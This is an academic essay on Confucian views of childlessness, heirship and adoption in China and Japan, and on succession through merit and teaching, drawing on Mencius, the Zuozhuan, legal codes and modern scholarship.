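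Later Jesuits found other ways to make celibacy less alarming. Alfonso Vagnone's 1629 collection of saints' lives included married women who did their duty to the line by bearing children, then asked their husbands' consent to give up sex. Giulio Aleni drew on Augustine to answer the question of what would happen if everyone chose chastity. He argued that there was little need to worry, because few people could manage it. If everyone did, the human race would end early, but it would consist only of good people, and God might prefer this to a world that ended with both good and wicked people. Aleni's answer is consistent, but it would hardly have reassured Ricci's scholar, who was upset at the loss of a single bloodline.

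Xu Dashou (1580–1650), a Confucian who had studied Christianity with Aleni before turning against it, attacked the missionaries on practical grounds. They taught that having no son was not a serious failing, and they condemned concubinage. According to Xu, a man named Zhou heard this and immediately sent away his concubine, who was the mother of his son, and nobody knew what had become of the child. Xu, who thought women should remain chaste but men need not, also objected that the Christian rules would forbid a childless widower to remarry.

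In his *Argumentative Text Against Catholicism* (1790), the Korean Confucian An Chŏngbok bases his objections on the basic human relations. He says that a teaching that prizes celibacy cuts off the bond between husband and wife. He also objects to Christians calling the body an enemy, because the body came from one's parents and hating it damages the bond between father and son. Both objections would apply even to a celibate whose married brothers could continue the ancestral sacrifices.

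### Choosing childlessness today

Burapa asks what Mencius would think of people who now decide not to have children, and sorts their reasons into medical ones, individualistic ones and worries about being a parent. Wang Haicheng would drop the old maxim, whereas Burapa keeps it and argues that Mencius cared more about raising children well than about having them. He thought that people are born with the beginnings of virtue, which he compared to sprouts, and that these die without care. Burapa also cites the story that his mother moved house twice, away from a graveyard and then from a market, until she found a home beside a school where the boy copied good manners. (The story comes from a Han dynasty collection compiled more than two centuries after his death, so it is better evidence of how people remembered Mencius than of what he thought.)

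On this basis Burapa concludes that Mencius would accept medical reasons, such as the risk of passing on a serious hereditary disease. Mencius would feel for the couple, and they could still adopt. But a couple who adopt are no longer childless in the relevant sense, so the argument excuses them from giving birth but leaves open whether they may choose not to raise anyone at all.

Burapa thinks Mencius would reject individualistic reasons for not having children, such as freedom, career and money. Confucians hold that people become who they are through their relations with others, and someone who avoids children purely for personal benefit is avoiding those relations. Yet Burapa grants that teachers, friends and subjects of a ruler also develop through their relations, and directs the criticism especially at people who neglect both their own families and other people's children. A childless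 teacher who looks after her parents would largely escape this criticism, though she would still leave them without descendants, which is what 4A26 is about.

Burapa finds no clear verdict on people who doubt that they would be good parents, or who fear for a child in the present state of the world. Mencius might advise them to build up their *qi*, the vital energy he connected with moral strength, and tell governments to make it easier to raise children. The advice to governments sounds like Mencius, who blamed King Hui and not the hungry for the famine in Liang. The advice about *qi* suits people who lack confidence, but it does not answer someone who has concluded after calm thought that the child would have a bad life.

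Burapa has shown that Mencius expected a great deal of parents, but this does not imply that Mencius would let people choose not to become parents. The text gives little sign that he would, apart from his respect for Bo Yi.

### Women and daughters

The duty in 4A26 belongs to a son, but he needed a woman to fulfil it, and she often took the blame when they had no heir, as the old rule on divorcing a wife without a son shows. Burapa notes that people still criticise childless women more than childless men, and sometimes assume that infertile women who wanted children chose not to have them. Qiu and Cheng defend early Confucianism against the charge that it demanded only submission from wives, citing Confucius's teaching that the ancient kings respected theirs. But they explain this respect by saying that the wife bears the children who continue the family, which leaves a childless wife with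 a poor claim to it.

A family with five daughters and no son was ordinarily said to have no posterity, but only one of the four reasons for the duty supports this. A daughter continues her parents' bodies exactly as a son does, and she can marry. She can also finish her parents' work. Ban Zhao, a scholar of the first and second centuries CE, helped complete the history of the Han dynasty that her father had started and her brother had continued. Only the sacrifices excluded daughters, because a married woman served at the altar of her husband's ancestors. Custom assigned her there, but the idea of feeding or remembering one's parents doesn't require a son to do it.

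## Whether an adopted heir can continue the line

Many men in China had no son to succeed them, and they usually adopted one. Bernhardt (2014), in *Women and Property in China, 960–1949, Introduction and Conclusion*, draws on two studies of lineage records from the Ming and Qing dynasties (1368–1912), in which 19 percent of 23,029 married men had no son who lived to adulthood.

A brother's son was the easiest heir to adopt. Jenne (2021), in *The Challenges of Adoption in Imperial China*, describes an 1856 contract in which a man named Sendie gave his son Dekeng to his brother Chengdie, who had no sons, for 14 silver dollars of "milk money". Sendie had two other sons to care for him and sacrifice to him. The Chinese term for such a transfer, *guoji*, means "to cross over and continue", because the boy leaves his father's line and continues his uncle's.

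Confucians accepted this, but they disagreed about adopting a boy from outside the family. Under the shared-descent rule, only an agnate (a relative through the male line, who in China shared the surname) may become a man's heir and offer the sacrifices to his ancestors. A nephew qualifies, as does a distant cousin's son, but a daughter's son does not. Tran notes in *Marriage and Family in China* that late imperial law and custom treated the most distant paternal relative as closer kin than the nearest maternal one. The opposing view, heirship by nurture, is that raising a child can make it one's own without shared descent.

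### Whose food the dead will eat

An early statement of the rule appears in a ghost story in the *Zuozhuan*. Shensheng, the crown prince of Jin, had hanged himself after his father's favourite wife framed him for attempted poisoning. In 650 BCE his old retainer Hu Tu met his ghost on the road. The ghost complained that his half-brother, Duke Hui, had behaved improperly. He said God had allowed him to give Jin to the neighbouring state of Qin, which would sacrifice to him.

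Hu Tu replied that spirits do not enjoy offerings from those who are not of their kind, and that people do not sacrifice to those who are not of their clan. If Qin took Jin, the prince would presumably receive no offerings. He added that the people of Jin had done nothing wrong. The prince's ghost agreed to ask again, and reported a week later that only the guilty man would suffer, at Han. Qin captured Duke Hui in battle there in 645 BCE.

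The rule comes up again in 629 BC, when the state of Wei had just moved its capital. Its duke dreamed that Kangshu, the founder of his house, complained that Xiang was stealing his offerings. Xiang was a Xia dynasty king who had once lived on the site, so the duke ordered sacrifices to him as well. His minister Ning Wuzi objected that spirits do not accept offerings from people who are not their kin, and asked what Qi and Zeng were doing. Descendants of the Xia ruled those two small states and were responsible for sacrificing to Xiang.

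Neither minister was talking about adoption, and each was correcting someone who assumed the rule did not hold. The prince's ghost expected ample offerings in Qin, and the duke thought that Xiang could live on food meant for another family's ancestor. So the rule may not have been common knowledge, though a storyteller could also have made the ghost ignorant to serve the plot.

The classical rule on adoption is in the mourning chapter of the *Ceremonies and Rites*, in an old commentary now part of the text. The commentator says that an heir must come from the same descent group and should be a younger son, because an eldest son has his own father's line to continue. He says the purpose is to keep the main line of the descent group from ending, and he seems not to have worried about the smaller branches. By that standard, Chengdie might not have needed an heir, since his brother had three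 sons.

Goldin's *Han Law and the Regulation of Interpersonal Relations* reports the historian Xing Yitian's finding that this chapter's ranking of relatives entered the legal system only in 267 CE. Until then it was a Confucian ideal, and a Han official could decide a case about fathers and sons without it.

### The fall of Zeng

Zeng, one of the two states that Ning Wuzi had expected to feed King Xiang, fell in 567 BCE. The *Spring and Autumn Annals*, the terse chronicle of the state of Lu, records this in only four characters: "Ju people extinguished Zeng". The *Zuozhuan* describes an ordinary conquest by a neighbour and attributes Zeng's fall to its reliance on gifts for protection.

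The *Guliang* commentary, which looks for moral judgments in the wording of the *Annals*, rejects the account of the conquest. It holds that the *Annals* dates the destruction of a proper Chinese state to the day, of a minor state to the month, and of a barbarian state only to the season. Zeng was a proper Chinese state, but its entry gives only the season, so the commentary concludes that nobody destroyed it by force. Instead, a man of another surname had come to preside over its sacrifices, which the commentary calls "the way to extinction". It adds that a state can perish without knowing it.

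On this account, Zeng still had a ruler, a population and food on its altars. *Chapter XI. Religion*, part of an English history of early China, distinguishes the loss of a state from the loss of a dynasty. When a dynasty falls, most people live much as before, and only the ruling family's sacrifices stop. The *Guliang* commentator goes further. In his account, even the sacrifices continued in Zeng, but they had become worthless because the wrong man offered them.

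Later commentators described this wrong heir as a close relative of the ruler. According to the Han scholar He Xiu, the ruler of Zeng had no son by his wife from Ju, but their daughter had married back into Ju and had a boy, whom the ruler wanted to succeed him. If so, the heir who extinguished Zeng was the old ruler's grandson. He was as closely related to the ruler by blood as a son's son would have been, but he could not continue the line because he was descended through a daughter.

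The *Guliang* version is doubtful as history. It depends on a missing date, while the *Zuozhuan* version requires no hidden meaning and fits what larger states were doing to smaller ones all over China. But Confucians still cited Zeng for two thousand years as proof that a line can die out while somebody still performs its rites.

### Chen Chun and the butcher's ghost

None of these texts explains why spirits should refuse a stranger's food. Chen Chun (1159–1223), a student of the Song dynasty philosopher Zhu Xi, offered a reason in his *Beixi ziyi*, a glossary of philosophical terms. His explanation depends on *qi*, which in Song philosophy is both the material of all things, including living bodies and spirits, and the energy in them. A man's *qi* disperses when he dies, but his descendants have the same *qi*. When one of them sacrifices sincerely, his *qi* stirs what remains of his ancestor's,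 and the ancestor comes. A stranger can't bring the ancestor this way, however sincere he is, because he doesn't share the ancestor's *qi*.

Chen illustrates this with a story about a family that hired a medium to call down its ancestors. Afterwards the medium said he had seen a gentleman in official robes who did not dare approach the food, while a ghost with wild hair and an open coat, holding a butcher's knife, marched up and ate it. The head of the house could not explain this, but an old man said that the family had once lacked an heir and taken in a butcher's son, who was now performing the sacrifice and had summoned his own forefathers.

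Chen complains that families in his day were ashamed of having no son and secretly brought up a boy of another surname instead of openly adopting a kinsman. They seemed to have an heir, he says, but their line had already ended. He puts Zeng in the same class. He also includes the Qin dynasty, because of a rumour that the First Emperor's real father was a merchant named Lü Buwei. On Chen's theory, then, an unfaithful wife could end her husband's line without anyone knowing, and his ancestors would go hungry even if the son faithfully made offerings of food to them.

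If *qi* is what matters, a surname is only evidence of it. Chen saw that this evidence could mislead, since emperors had granted surnames as rewards and people had hidden or changed their own, so he advised choosing a near relative whose origins were clear. But the same reasoning favours a daughter's son over a distant cousin, and Chen admits that many people of his time thought so. He responds by citing Jia Chong, a third-century minister whose family made his daughter's son the heir. A court expert on ritual condemned the arrangement as a breach of order. Chen grants that the *qi* is close in such a case but still rejects the boy because the surname is different, which defends the custom by abandoning his own explanation for it.

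His theory also gave Confucians who sacrificed only in remembrance no reason to require shared descent. They could still support the rule as a way of keeping families in order, but then a good enough reason could justify an exception.

### Surname and property in the law

Lawmakers punished adoption across surnames long before Chen wrote. Under the Tang code of 653, a man who adopted a boy of another surname faced a year of penal servitude, and whoever gave him the boy got fifty strokes. The code made an exception for abandoned children aged three or under, who could take the surname of the person who found them.

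Bernhardt (1995), in *The Inheritance Rights of Daughters*, quotes a Tang rule that a household "without heirs" is extinct. The Chinese for "without heirs" is *wuhou*, the same two characters Mencius uses in 4A26. A properly adopted heir prevented extinction. He had all the rights and duties of a son by birth, even if relatives appointed him after the couple had died.

In the Song dynasty, officials were less generous to an heir whom relatives appointed after the couple's death. He could receive at most a third of the estate, and the rest went to any daughters and the state. Bernhardt attributes the change mainly to the state's need for money to pay for a very expensive army. She describes a dispute from the 1240s in which Tian Tongshi wanted his son to become a dead man's heir and take the whole estate. He settled for a quarter when he learned that the unmarried daughters would get three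 quarters.

The early Ming government required a family without sons to adopt a nephew from the lineage as heir, at first the one most closely related to the dead husband. Bernhardt shows that this severely hurt daughters. In the Song, a daughter without brothers could inherit when her parents died, but under the new rule she came after every paternal cousin out to the fourth degree. Widows gradually recovered some power, and in the mid-Qing they gained the right to choose freely among the nephews.

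Ming and Qing law also required an adopted heir to have his new family's surname already, and the penalty for breaking this rule was sixty blows. Jenne notes that foster parents could not change a ward's surname. The exception for small foundlings remained, but the Qing code added that a man could not make a foundling his heir merely because he had no son. Lineages had their own rules. Around 1870 the Liu lineage of Anhui province threatened its members with sixty blows for adopting a boy of another surname, which it said "tinges the purity of our lineage", or for giving a son to a family of another surname. It also punished adopting a kinsman of the wrong generation, because an heir had to be one generation below his adoptive father in the family tree.

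The Liu evidently cared about purity, but land was also at stake. Many southern lineages owned large estates in common, and a boy adopted from outside would have acquired a share. When a man died without a son, the nephews who stood to inherit had the most reason to invoke the spirits' dislike of strangers. Among the 430 inheritance cases from the Song to the Qing that Bernhardt collected, lawsuits over adopting an heir outnumber those over dividing property among sons by four to one, although most families did have sons. The belief about spirits could still be sincere, but the laws are poor evidence for how widely people held it.

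### Dong Zhongshu's two judgments

The best-known support for the view that upbringing can make someone an heir comes from Dong Zhongshu, a second-century BCE scholar who did most to make Confucianism the official teaching of the Han dynasty. Dong wrote a book on how to decide legal cases by the principles of the *Spring and Autumn Annals*. It contained 232 model cases for officials to follow, involving invented people with names like "Mr. A" (Ho, *Confucian Jurisprudence in Practice*, 2013). Only six cases survive, and two of them are about adoption. Liang translates both in *A Study of Legal Tradition of China from a Culture Perspective*.

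In one case, A has no son. He finds an abandoned child, B, by the roadside and brings him up as his own. B grows up, kills someone and tells A, who hides him. The question is whether A should be punished for hiding a murderer.

Dong concludes that A did right to hide B. He reasons that A had no son and raised B, and that nobody can change their relationship even though A did not beget him. He supports this with a line from the *Book of Poetry* about a wasp that carries off another insect's young. He then applies a principle he finds in the *Annals*, that a father conceals his son's wrongdoing.

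This privilege of concealment also appears in the *Analects*, where Confucius says that an upright father covers up for his son and a son for his father. *Dong Zhongshu's Chunqiu jueyu Reconsidered (2014)* treats it as a development from earlier legal practice, so Dong probably did not invent it for this case. He granted it to a man who had found his son on the road. His decision was generous even by later standards. An edict of 66 BCE, which Liang quotes, excused children who hid their parents, but referred parents who hid a child guilty of a capital crime to the chief justice for a ruling.

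In the other case, A has a son, B, and gives him to C, who raises him. Years later A gets drunk and tells B, "You are my son." B is furious and beats him twenty times with a stick. A, who still thinks of B as his son, goes to the magistrate.

If A was right, B would be beheaded, the penalty for beating one's father. Dong finds B not guilty. In the Chinese text, he says that A fathered B but could not raise him and gave him to C, so the bond of duty between A and B was already cut. When B beat A, who was drunk, it therefore did not count as beating his father.

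In both judgments, Dong looks at what A and B have actually been to each other, and upbringing decides the result. A man who raises a child he did not beget is the child's father, while a man who gives away his biological child no longer counts as one. This fits Goldin's account of what Confucians wanted from the law in this period. Earlier rulers had used law mainly to list what each subject owed the state and punish failures, while Confucians wanted judges to uphold what people owed one another because of how they were related.

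But the judgments are weaker evidence about heirs than people sometimes think. Only the foundling is clearly of unknown descent. B in the second case may well have gone to an uncle, as Dekeng did, in which case no one would have objected to the adoption. Dong also says nothing about sacrifices. He decides whom the law should punish, and a strict follower of the shared-descent rule could accept his rulings and still deny that the foundling's offerings would reach A's ancestors. However, Dong begins his reasoning from the fact that A had no son, which would be a strange fact to stress if he thought A still had none after adopting B.

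Madam Yu, the wife of an official named He, quoted Dong's judgments in a petition in 330 CE, and Liang traces the surviving text to that petition. She had no children and had raised one of her husband's nephews from infancy. Then a concubine bore her husband a son, and people told her that the nephew should return to his first family because her husband now had an heir of his own. She argued that if Dong had let a foundling count as a son, and had let a man beat the father who gave him away, then the boy she had raised was surely hers.

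The nephew satisfied the shared-descent rule because he was related to the family through the male line. Her opponents saw him as a stopgap whom the family could return once it had a real son. She thought that years of care had already made him her son, and that another boy's birth could not change that. The officials who considered her petition disagreed with one another.

### Adoption across surnames in practice

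Later families often ignored the prohibition. In *Getting an Heir* (1990), Waltner studied adoption in the late Ming and early Qing, using legal codes, medical and ritual texts, local histories, biographies and fiction. Ritual and law allowed adoption only within the surname, but she found that adoption across surnames was relatively common and that some writers openly justified it.

Ideas of the time about how a child's character forms made such a defence easier. People believed that the moment of conception and early teaching shaped his character, as well as what he inherited from his father, and that a pregnant woman's conduct educated the child in her womb. An adoptive parent could provide only the early teaching, but this was considered a real part of forming a person. Relatives through women, such as a sister's or a daughter's son, were more acceptable as heirs than strangers but less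 acceptable than a nephew on the father's side.

Families with only daughters had another way round the rule. A daughter's husband could move in with her parents, and some or all of the couple's children would take her family's surname. Occasionally the husband took it too. Chen Chun would not have accepted these children as heirs, because their *qi* came from their father and only their surname came from their mother's family. But the daughter's parents got grandchildren of their own blood and someone to look after them in old age. Jenne notes that such marriages sometimes ended up before a magistrate because the husband had threatened to take the children back to his own family.

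*A Desire for Continuity* (Segawa 2021) analyses the genealogy of a lineage at Sha Tin in Hong Kong, which covers several centuries. The genealogy contains many adopted agnates, but also sons from outside the lineage, whom it lists separately as *yuzi*. In other cases, the family entrusted a dead man's worship to someone else. So even a lineage that recorded these distinctions could include outsiders in its genealogy, and a man could go on receiving offerings without a full heir.

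Writers on adoption worried most about divided loyalty, which is also common in the fiction Waltner discusses. Jenne connects this worry with Mencius's remark that Heaven gives each creature a single root. Mencius makes the remark (3A5) while criticising Yi Zhi, a Mohist who taught that people should love everyone equally but gave his own parents a lavish funeral. Although the passage isn't about adoption, the remark applies to it. If a person can have only one root, an adopted son must belong either to his birth parents or to his adoptive parents, and someone has to decide which.

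### The emperor who would not change fathers

This question divided the Ming court in 1521. The Zhengde emperor had died without a son or a brother, and the throne went to his thirteen-year-old cousin Zhu Houcong, who became the Jiajing emperor. Most senior officials, led by the grand secretary Yang Tinghe, held that the new emperor had to become the adopted son of his uncle, the Hongzhi emperor, Zhengde's father. The throne would then pass from father to son, as they thought it should.

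Under the mourning rules, an adopted heir was supposed to wear the heaviest mourning for his adoptive father for three years, and to mourn his birth father for only one year, as he would an uncle. Yang wanted Jiajing to call Hongzhi his father and his dead birth father his uncle, and to sacrifice to them as such. He proposed giving the birth father one of his nephews as an heir, so that he would not be left without posterity.

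Jiajing refused, and a junior official, Zhang Cong, gave him an argument. Zhang said that the emperor had inherited the throne without taking a place in his uncle's family. Earlier emperors had adopted boys and raised them in the palace as heirs, but nobody had done this with Jiajing. He was also his father's only son, and Zhang did not think a son should cut himself off from his parents for the sake of an empire.

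Hongzhi died two years before Jiajing was born, so the two views of heirship lead to different conclusions. Jiajing met the shared-descent rule because he was Hongzhi's nephew through the male line. But by Dong Zhongshu's standard he owed Hongzhi nothing as a son, because Hongzhi had not raised him, while his own father had both begotten and raised him.

The emperor won by force. As Jenne recounts, he raised his dead father to the rank of emperor, gave him an imperial tomb, and executed or banished courtiers who disagreed. When more than two hundred officials knelt outside the palace in protest in 1524, he had many of them flogged, and at least sixteen died. Hongzhi had a successor on the throne but was left without an heir in the family sense.

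The Qing court took adoption further in 1875, when the Tongzhi emperor died childless and his cousin Guangxu succeeded him. Guangxu became the adopted son of Tongzhi's father, and a son of Guangxu's was to become Tongzhi's heir, but Guangxu never had a son. Planning to continue a dead man's line through a child not yet born could only make sense to people who thought of an heir mainly as someone to fill a place in the family line.

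### Japan

Japanese families adopted outsiders much more freely than Chinese families did. They had to continue the *ie*, or house, which had a name, property, an occupation and often a hereditary rank. In China brothers divided their father's property equally, but a Japanese house normally passed whole to one successor. If the head had no son, or only an incompetent one, he could adopt a man from another family. Often he married this man to his daughter, and the son-in-law took the house's name and became its next head.

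A samurai house lived on a stipend from its lord, who could stop paying if the house had no heir. In the early seventeenth century the shogunate, Japan's military government, refused to recognise adoptions that lords made on their deathbeds. It abolished many great houses on this ground, which left their retainers without work. It relaxed the rule in 1651, after a plot by masterless samurai.

In 1663 the shogunate told its retainers to look first among relatives of the same surname when adopting, such as younger brothers, nephews and cousins. If they found no one suitable, they could adopt a son-in-law, a daughter's son, a sister's son or a half-brother by a different father. The preference for the same surname follows the Chinese rule, but that rule excludes everyone in the second group.

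In *Adoption and Samurai Mobility in Tokugawa Japan* (1970), the historian Ray A. Moore found that adopted heirs made up about a quarter of successors in samurai houses in the seventeenth century, well over a third in the eighteenth and almost two fifths in the nineteenth. These figures include adopted kinsmen, so they do not give the share of outsiders. Even so, if every house had needed a son by birth, a large part of the samurai class would have disappeared within a few generations.

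Japanese Confucians had read the same classics as Chen Chun, and the custom embarrassed some of them. I. J. McMullen describes their debate during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries in *Non-Agnatic Adoption* (1975). The harshest critics belonged to the school of Yamazaki Ansai, who wanted to follow Zhu Xi strictly. They held that an outsider did not share the ancestors' *qi* (in Japanese, *ki*) and therefore could not continue the line or sacrifice to them. Ansai's pupil Asami Keisai wrote a treatise against the practice. By the school's reasoning, many Japanese houses that still received stipends had already perished, as Zeng had.

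Others were more willing to accommodate Japanese custom, which Confucian scholars in Japan sometimes followed themselves. Kumazawa Banzan, one of the most prominent of the seventeenth century, became his maternal grandfather's heir and took his surname, which is what Chen Chun condemned in the case of Jia Chong.

The critics could not show that the adopted heirs had done badly. The houses kept their names and ranks, served their lords and honoured their former heads. Judged by these results, the custom was a success, and a retainer with a family to feed had little reason to give it up. But the critics objected that adoptive ancestors received nothing from an adopted heir's rites, even when he performed them properly, as Chen's butcher's son had.

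### What the two views disagree about

Both sides accept an adopted nephew as an heir, so neither requires a son by birth. Both also think a child owes a great deal to the people who raised him. Followers of the shared-descent rule could still accept that a foundling might love, support and mourn his adoptive father.

The shared-descent rule and the view of heirship by nurture differ on whether anything that happens after a child's birth can make up for a lack of shared descent. Under the shared-descent rule, adoption moves a boy within a line he already belongs to, and no amount of care can bring in someone born outside it. According to the view of heirship by nurture, raising a child creates the bond between parent and child, so a stranger's child can become an heir, and a father who gives his child away can stop being that child's father.

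## Continuing a predecessor through teaching and merit

The two views of adoption disagree about who can take a place in a family. Confucians also wrote about people who carried on a predecessor without joining his family, by ruling or teaching as he had. These successors kept their own surnames and fathers. Some writers ranked this kind of succession above keeping up a family, so it may seem to offer a childless man an alternative to the duty in 4A26.

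### Dying without perishing

In 549 BCE Shusun Bao, a minister of Lu, went on a mission to Jin, where Fan Xuanzi, the head of Jin's government, met him. In the *Zuozhuan*, Fan asks what the ancients meant by "to die and not perish" (the word for "perish", *xiu*, also means "to rot"). When Shusun does not answer, Fan wonders whether the saying describes his own family. He traces his ancestors from the house of Taotang, before Shun's time, through each dynasty down to the Fan of his own day.

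Shusun replies that this is only hereditary salary. He says that every state has families that keep their surname, guard their temple and never break off the sacrifices, and that even the highest salary does not count as "not perishing". As an example of a man who has not perished, he gives Zang Wenzhong, a dead minister of Lu whose words still stand. He has heard that the best thing is to establish virtue, the next best is to establish achievements, and the third is to establish words. If people have not discarded these after a long time, the man has not perished.

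Some of Zang Wenzhong's words appear earlier in the same chronicle. After a flood in Song in 683 BCE, its ruler blamed himself, and Zang predicted that the state would flourish. In a remark that Chinese speakers still quote, he said that the founders Yu and Tang had blamed themselves and risen quickly, while the last kings of their dynasties had blamed others and fallen suddenly.

Zang Wenzhong's family also wanted to last. In 550 BCE, a year before Shusun's conversation, his grandson Zang Wuzhong lost a feud and fled from Lu. He went to the town of Fang and offered to leave it if Lu would let his family's sacrifices continue. Lu made one of his half-brothers head of the clan, and he gave up the town and left for Qi. According to 5000yan's *Zang Wuzhong (A Nobleman of the State of Lu)*, Zang Wuzhong also believed that if a sage does not hold office in his own time, someone outstanding will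 appear among his descendants, so he evidently expected virtue to be rewarded through the bloodline.

Shusun must have known about the bargain over Fang. His own clan existed because of a similar bargain, in which his ancestor Shuya drank poison so that his line would continue in Lu. Shusun tells Fan only that a family line is ordinary, not that it is worthless or that a man with lasting words can do without one.

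Shusun was also answering a boast from Fan, whose government demanded heavy payments from smaller states. In the same year, Zichan of Zheng wrote to ask Fan whether he wanted people to say that he gave them life or that he lived by draining them. Fan was pleased and lowered the payments. Like Zichan, Shusun may have cared less about a theory of families than about getting a powerful man to think of his reputation.

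Jin drove the Fan clan out in 490 BCE. In 538, a steward called Niu, apparently Shusun's son by a woman he had met on the road, turned Shusun against his two sons by his wife and then starved him to death. Another son became head of Shusun's clan. People now remember Shusun mostly for what he told Fan Xuanzi, which is some evidence that he was right.

A man needs no children to establish virtue, achievements or words. According to *Li Jie*, a chapter of a Han dynasty collection of moral tales on the Chinese Text Project, the names of Bo Yi, Shu Qi and the loyal minister Bi Gan last as long as the sun and moon because of how they died. But people can admire a dead man without taking over anything from him, while an heir succeeds him. Shun was the most famous man to succeed someone without being born his heir.

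### Yao, Shun and the throne

Taotang was the house of Yao, so Fan Xuanzi was claiming descent from a ruler who chose his son-in-law Shun to succeed him instead of his son Dan Zhu.

In the Chinese Text Project translation of 5A5, Wan Zhang asks Mencius whether Yao gave the throne to Shun. Mencius says that no sovereign can give the throne to anyone, and that Heaven gave it to Shun. A sovereign can only present a man to Heaven, just as a great officer can present a man to his prince but cannot make the prince appoint him.

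Wan Zhang asks whether Heaven announced its choice of Shun in words. Mencius replies that Heaven does not speak and shows its will through a man's conduct and what comes of it. Yao had Shun preside over the sacrifices, and the spirits enjoyed them. He put Shun in charge of affairs, and the people were content. Shun assisted him for 28 years. After Yao died and the three years of mourning ended, Shun withdrew to the south of the South River, away from Yao's son, Dan Zhu. The princes came to Shun anyway, people brought their lawsuits to him, and singers sang about him. He took the throne only after this. Mencius says it would have been usurpation if Shun had moved into Yao's palace and put pressure on Dan Zhu.

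The question was practical in Mencius's lifetime. Around 316 BCE the king of Yan handed his state to his chief minister, Zizhi, after a courtier persuaded him that the offer would give him a reputation like Yao's. The crown prince rebelled, and Qi invaded during the civil war that followed. In 2B8 Mencius says the king had no right to give Yan away and Zizhi had no right to accept it. He compares the transfer to an official giving his rank and salary to a friend without telling the king.

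In 5A6 Wan Zhang raises the opposite complaint, that virtue had declined by the time of Yu because Yu left the throne to his son. Mencius answers that Yu, like Yao and Shun, presented his minister to Heaven. After the mourning for Yu, the minister, Yi, withdrew too, but this time the princes and litigants went to Yu's son Qi, because he was "the son of our sovereign". Mencius attributes this partly to Yi's shorter service. Shun had assisted Yao for 28 years and Yu had assisted Shun for 17, but Yi had only seven years to benefit the people. Qi was also able, unlike the sons of Yao and Shun.

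Mencius adds that to become ruler, a commoner needs both virtue like Shun's and a sovereign to recommend him, which is why Confucius never ruled. A man who inherits the throne keeps it unless he is as bad as the tyrants who were the last rulers of the Xia and Shang dynasties. So merit does not entitle anyone to rule, and a mediocre heir may keep out a better man. Mencius quotes Confucius as saying that the principle was the same whether rulers abdicated or left the throne to their sons.

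Shun does not become Yao's posterity in either chapter. He mourned Yao for three years, but his father was still Gusou, and in 5A4 Mencius praises him for supporting Gusou with the wealth of the whole kingdom. Nobody asked Shun to call Yao his father, whereas Ming officials asked the Jiajing emperor to call his uncle his father. Although Shun inherited the throne, Yao's family line continued through his son Dan Zhu. According to Sima Qian, Dan Zhu and Shun's son both received land to support their ancestors' sacrifices, and came to court as guests, not as subjects.

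The spirits who enjoyed Shun's offerings in 5A5 were probably those of heaven, earth, mountains and rivers, whom a ruler served because of his office, so the passage probably does not contradict the shared-descent rule. The *Book of Rites* comes closer to contradicting it. It lists the figures whom each early dynasty honoured in its greatest sacrifices, and Yao has one of the four places in the rites of Shun's house. The Han commentator Zheng Xuan (127–200) explains that rulers down to Shun's time chose men of virtue for these places, and that from the Xia onwards rulers gradually replaced them with men of their own surname. Zheng Xuan had no evidence about Shun's time that a historian would accept, but his comment shows that one of the most respected Confucian scholars could believe that the best rulers had chosen whom to honour by merit.

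In the *Zuozhuan*, Zichan recalls that a Zhou king married his eldest daughter to one of Shun's descendants and gave him the state of Chen. A prince of Chen fled to Qi in 672 BCE, and his family eventually took the throne there. King Xuan of Qi, whom Mencius advised for years, belonged to this family and so counted as Shun's descendant. In the Chinese Text Project's *Li Lou II*, the second half of Book 4, Mencius warns this king that ministers whom a ruler treats like dirt will treat him as a robber and an enemy.

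### The transmission of the Way

Two chapters before that warning, in 4B1, Mencius describes a man who did rule like Shun, King Wen of Zhou. He calls Shun a man of the eastern tribes and King Wen a man of the western ones. They lived more than a thousand years and a thousand *li* (roughly 400 kilometres) apart, but when they put their principles into practice in the central states, the results matched like the two halves of a tally, an object that officials split so that the holders could later prove their authority by fitting the pieces together.

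In this chapter, Shun and King Wen are alike, but Shun passes nothing on to King Wen. Strangers can also be alike, so likeness alone does not make one man another's successor. To connect the sages, Confucians needed to explain how each had learned from those before him.

In the last chapter of the *Mencius* (7B38), Mencius says that a little over five hundred years separated Yao and Shun from Tang, Tang from King Wen, and King Wen from Confucius. Some men knew a sage's Way because they had seen him, and others because they had heard of it. Mencius belonged to the second kind. In 4B22 he regrets that he was born too late to be a disciple of Confucius and says that he learned from others. He also says there that the influence of good and ordinary men alike runs out after five generations. Relatives in China stopped mourning one another at about the same distance, so he seems to have thought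 that a teaching, left to itself, would fade about as fast as kinship.

Han Yu (768–824), an essayist and official of the Tang dynasty, turned these hints into a line of succession. In *On the Origin of the Way* he says that Yao passed the Way to Shun, Shun to Yu, Yu to Tang, and Tang to King Wen, King Wu and the Duke of Zhou. They passed it to Confucius, and Confucius passed it to Mencius, after whose death, Han Yu says, nobody received it. Later Confucians called this succession *daotong*, the transmission of the Way.

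In this list, only King Wen and his two sons were close kin. Some who received a sage's Way even overthrew his descendants. Tang received Yu's Way and overthrew Yu's descendant, the last Xia king. King Wu likewise received Tang's Way and overthrew Tang's descendant, the last Shang king. Confucians did not think that either man had betrayed his predecessor. The Zhou founders still wanted the fallen families' lines to survive, so they gave them small states where they could keep up their sacrifices, including Qi, whose sacrifices Ning Wuzi expected to feed King Xiang.

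One of Han Yu's complaints against Buddhism was that monks abandoned their fathers. It's odd, then, that he defended the Confucian family with a line of succession that mostly ignored family ties. The historian Chen Yinke suggested that Han Yu took the idea from Chan (Zen) Buddhists, who traced their teaching from master to disciple and called the masters patriarchs, using the Chinese word for ancestors.

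The transmission could also resume after a very long break. Cheng Yi (1033–1107) claimed that his brother Cheng Hao, born fourteen hundred years after Mencius, had recovered the lost learning from the surviving classics. A capable reader can revive a teaching from a book alone, but a family line cannot be revived this way. Relatives often appointed an heir to a dead man, but the heir had to be a living person whose own line of descent was unbroken. Cheng Yi's contemporary Zhang Zai described reviving a teaching in the language of family lines. According to the *Analects*, the early Zhou rulers "continued broken lines" (*ji jue shi*), and Zhang Zai wanted to "continue the broken learning" (*ji jue xue*) of the sages.

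A student can inherit a teacher's ability without the teacher's other merits. In 4B24 Mencius recalls that Pang Meng learned all that the archer Yi could teach him, decided that Yi was the only better archer in the world, and killed him. Mencius says Yi was partly to blame and contrasts him with Zizhuo Ruzi, an archer of Zheng who fell ill on a raid and could not hold his bow. When Zizhuo Ruzi heard who was chasing him, he said he would live, because the pursuer had learned from one of his pupils, an upright man who would have chosen upright friends. The pursuer caught up and said he could not bear to use the master's own skill to hurt him. But he had orders from his prince, so he knocked the steel points off four arrows, shot them and went home.

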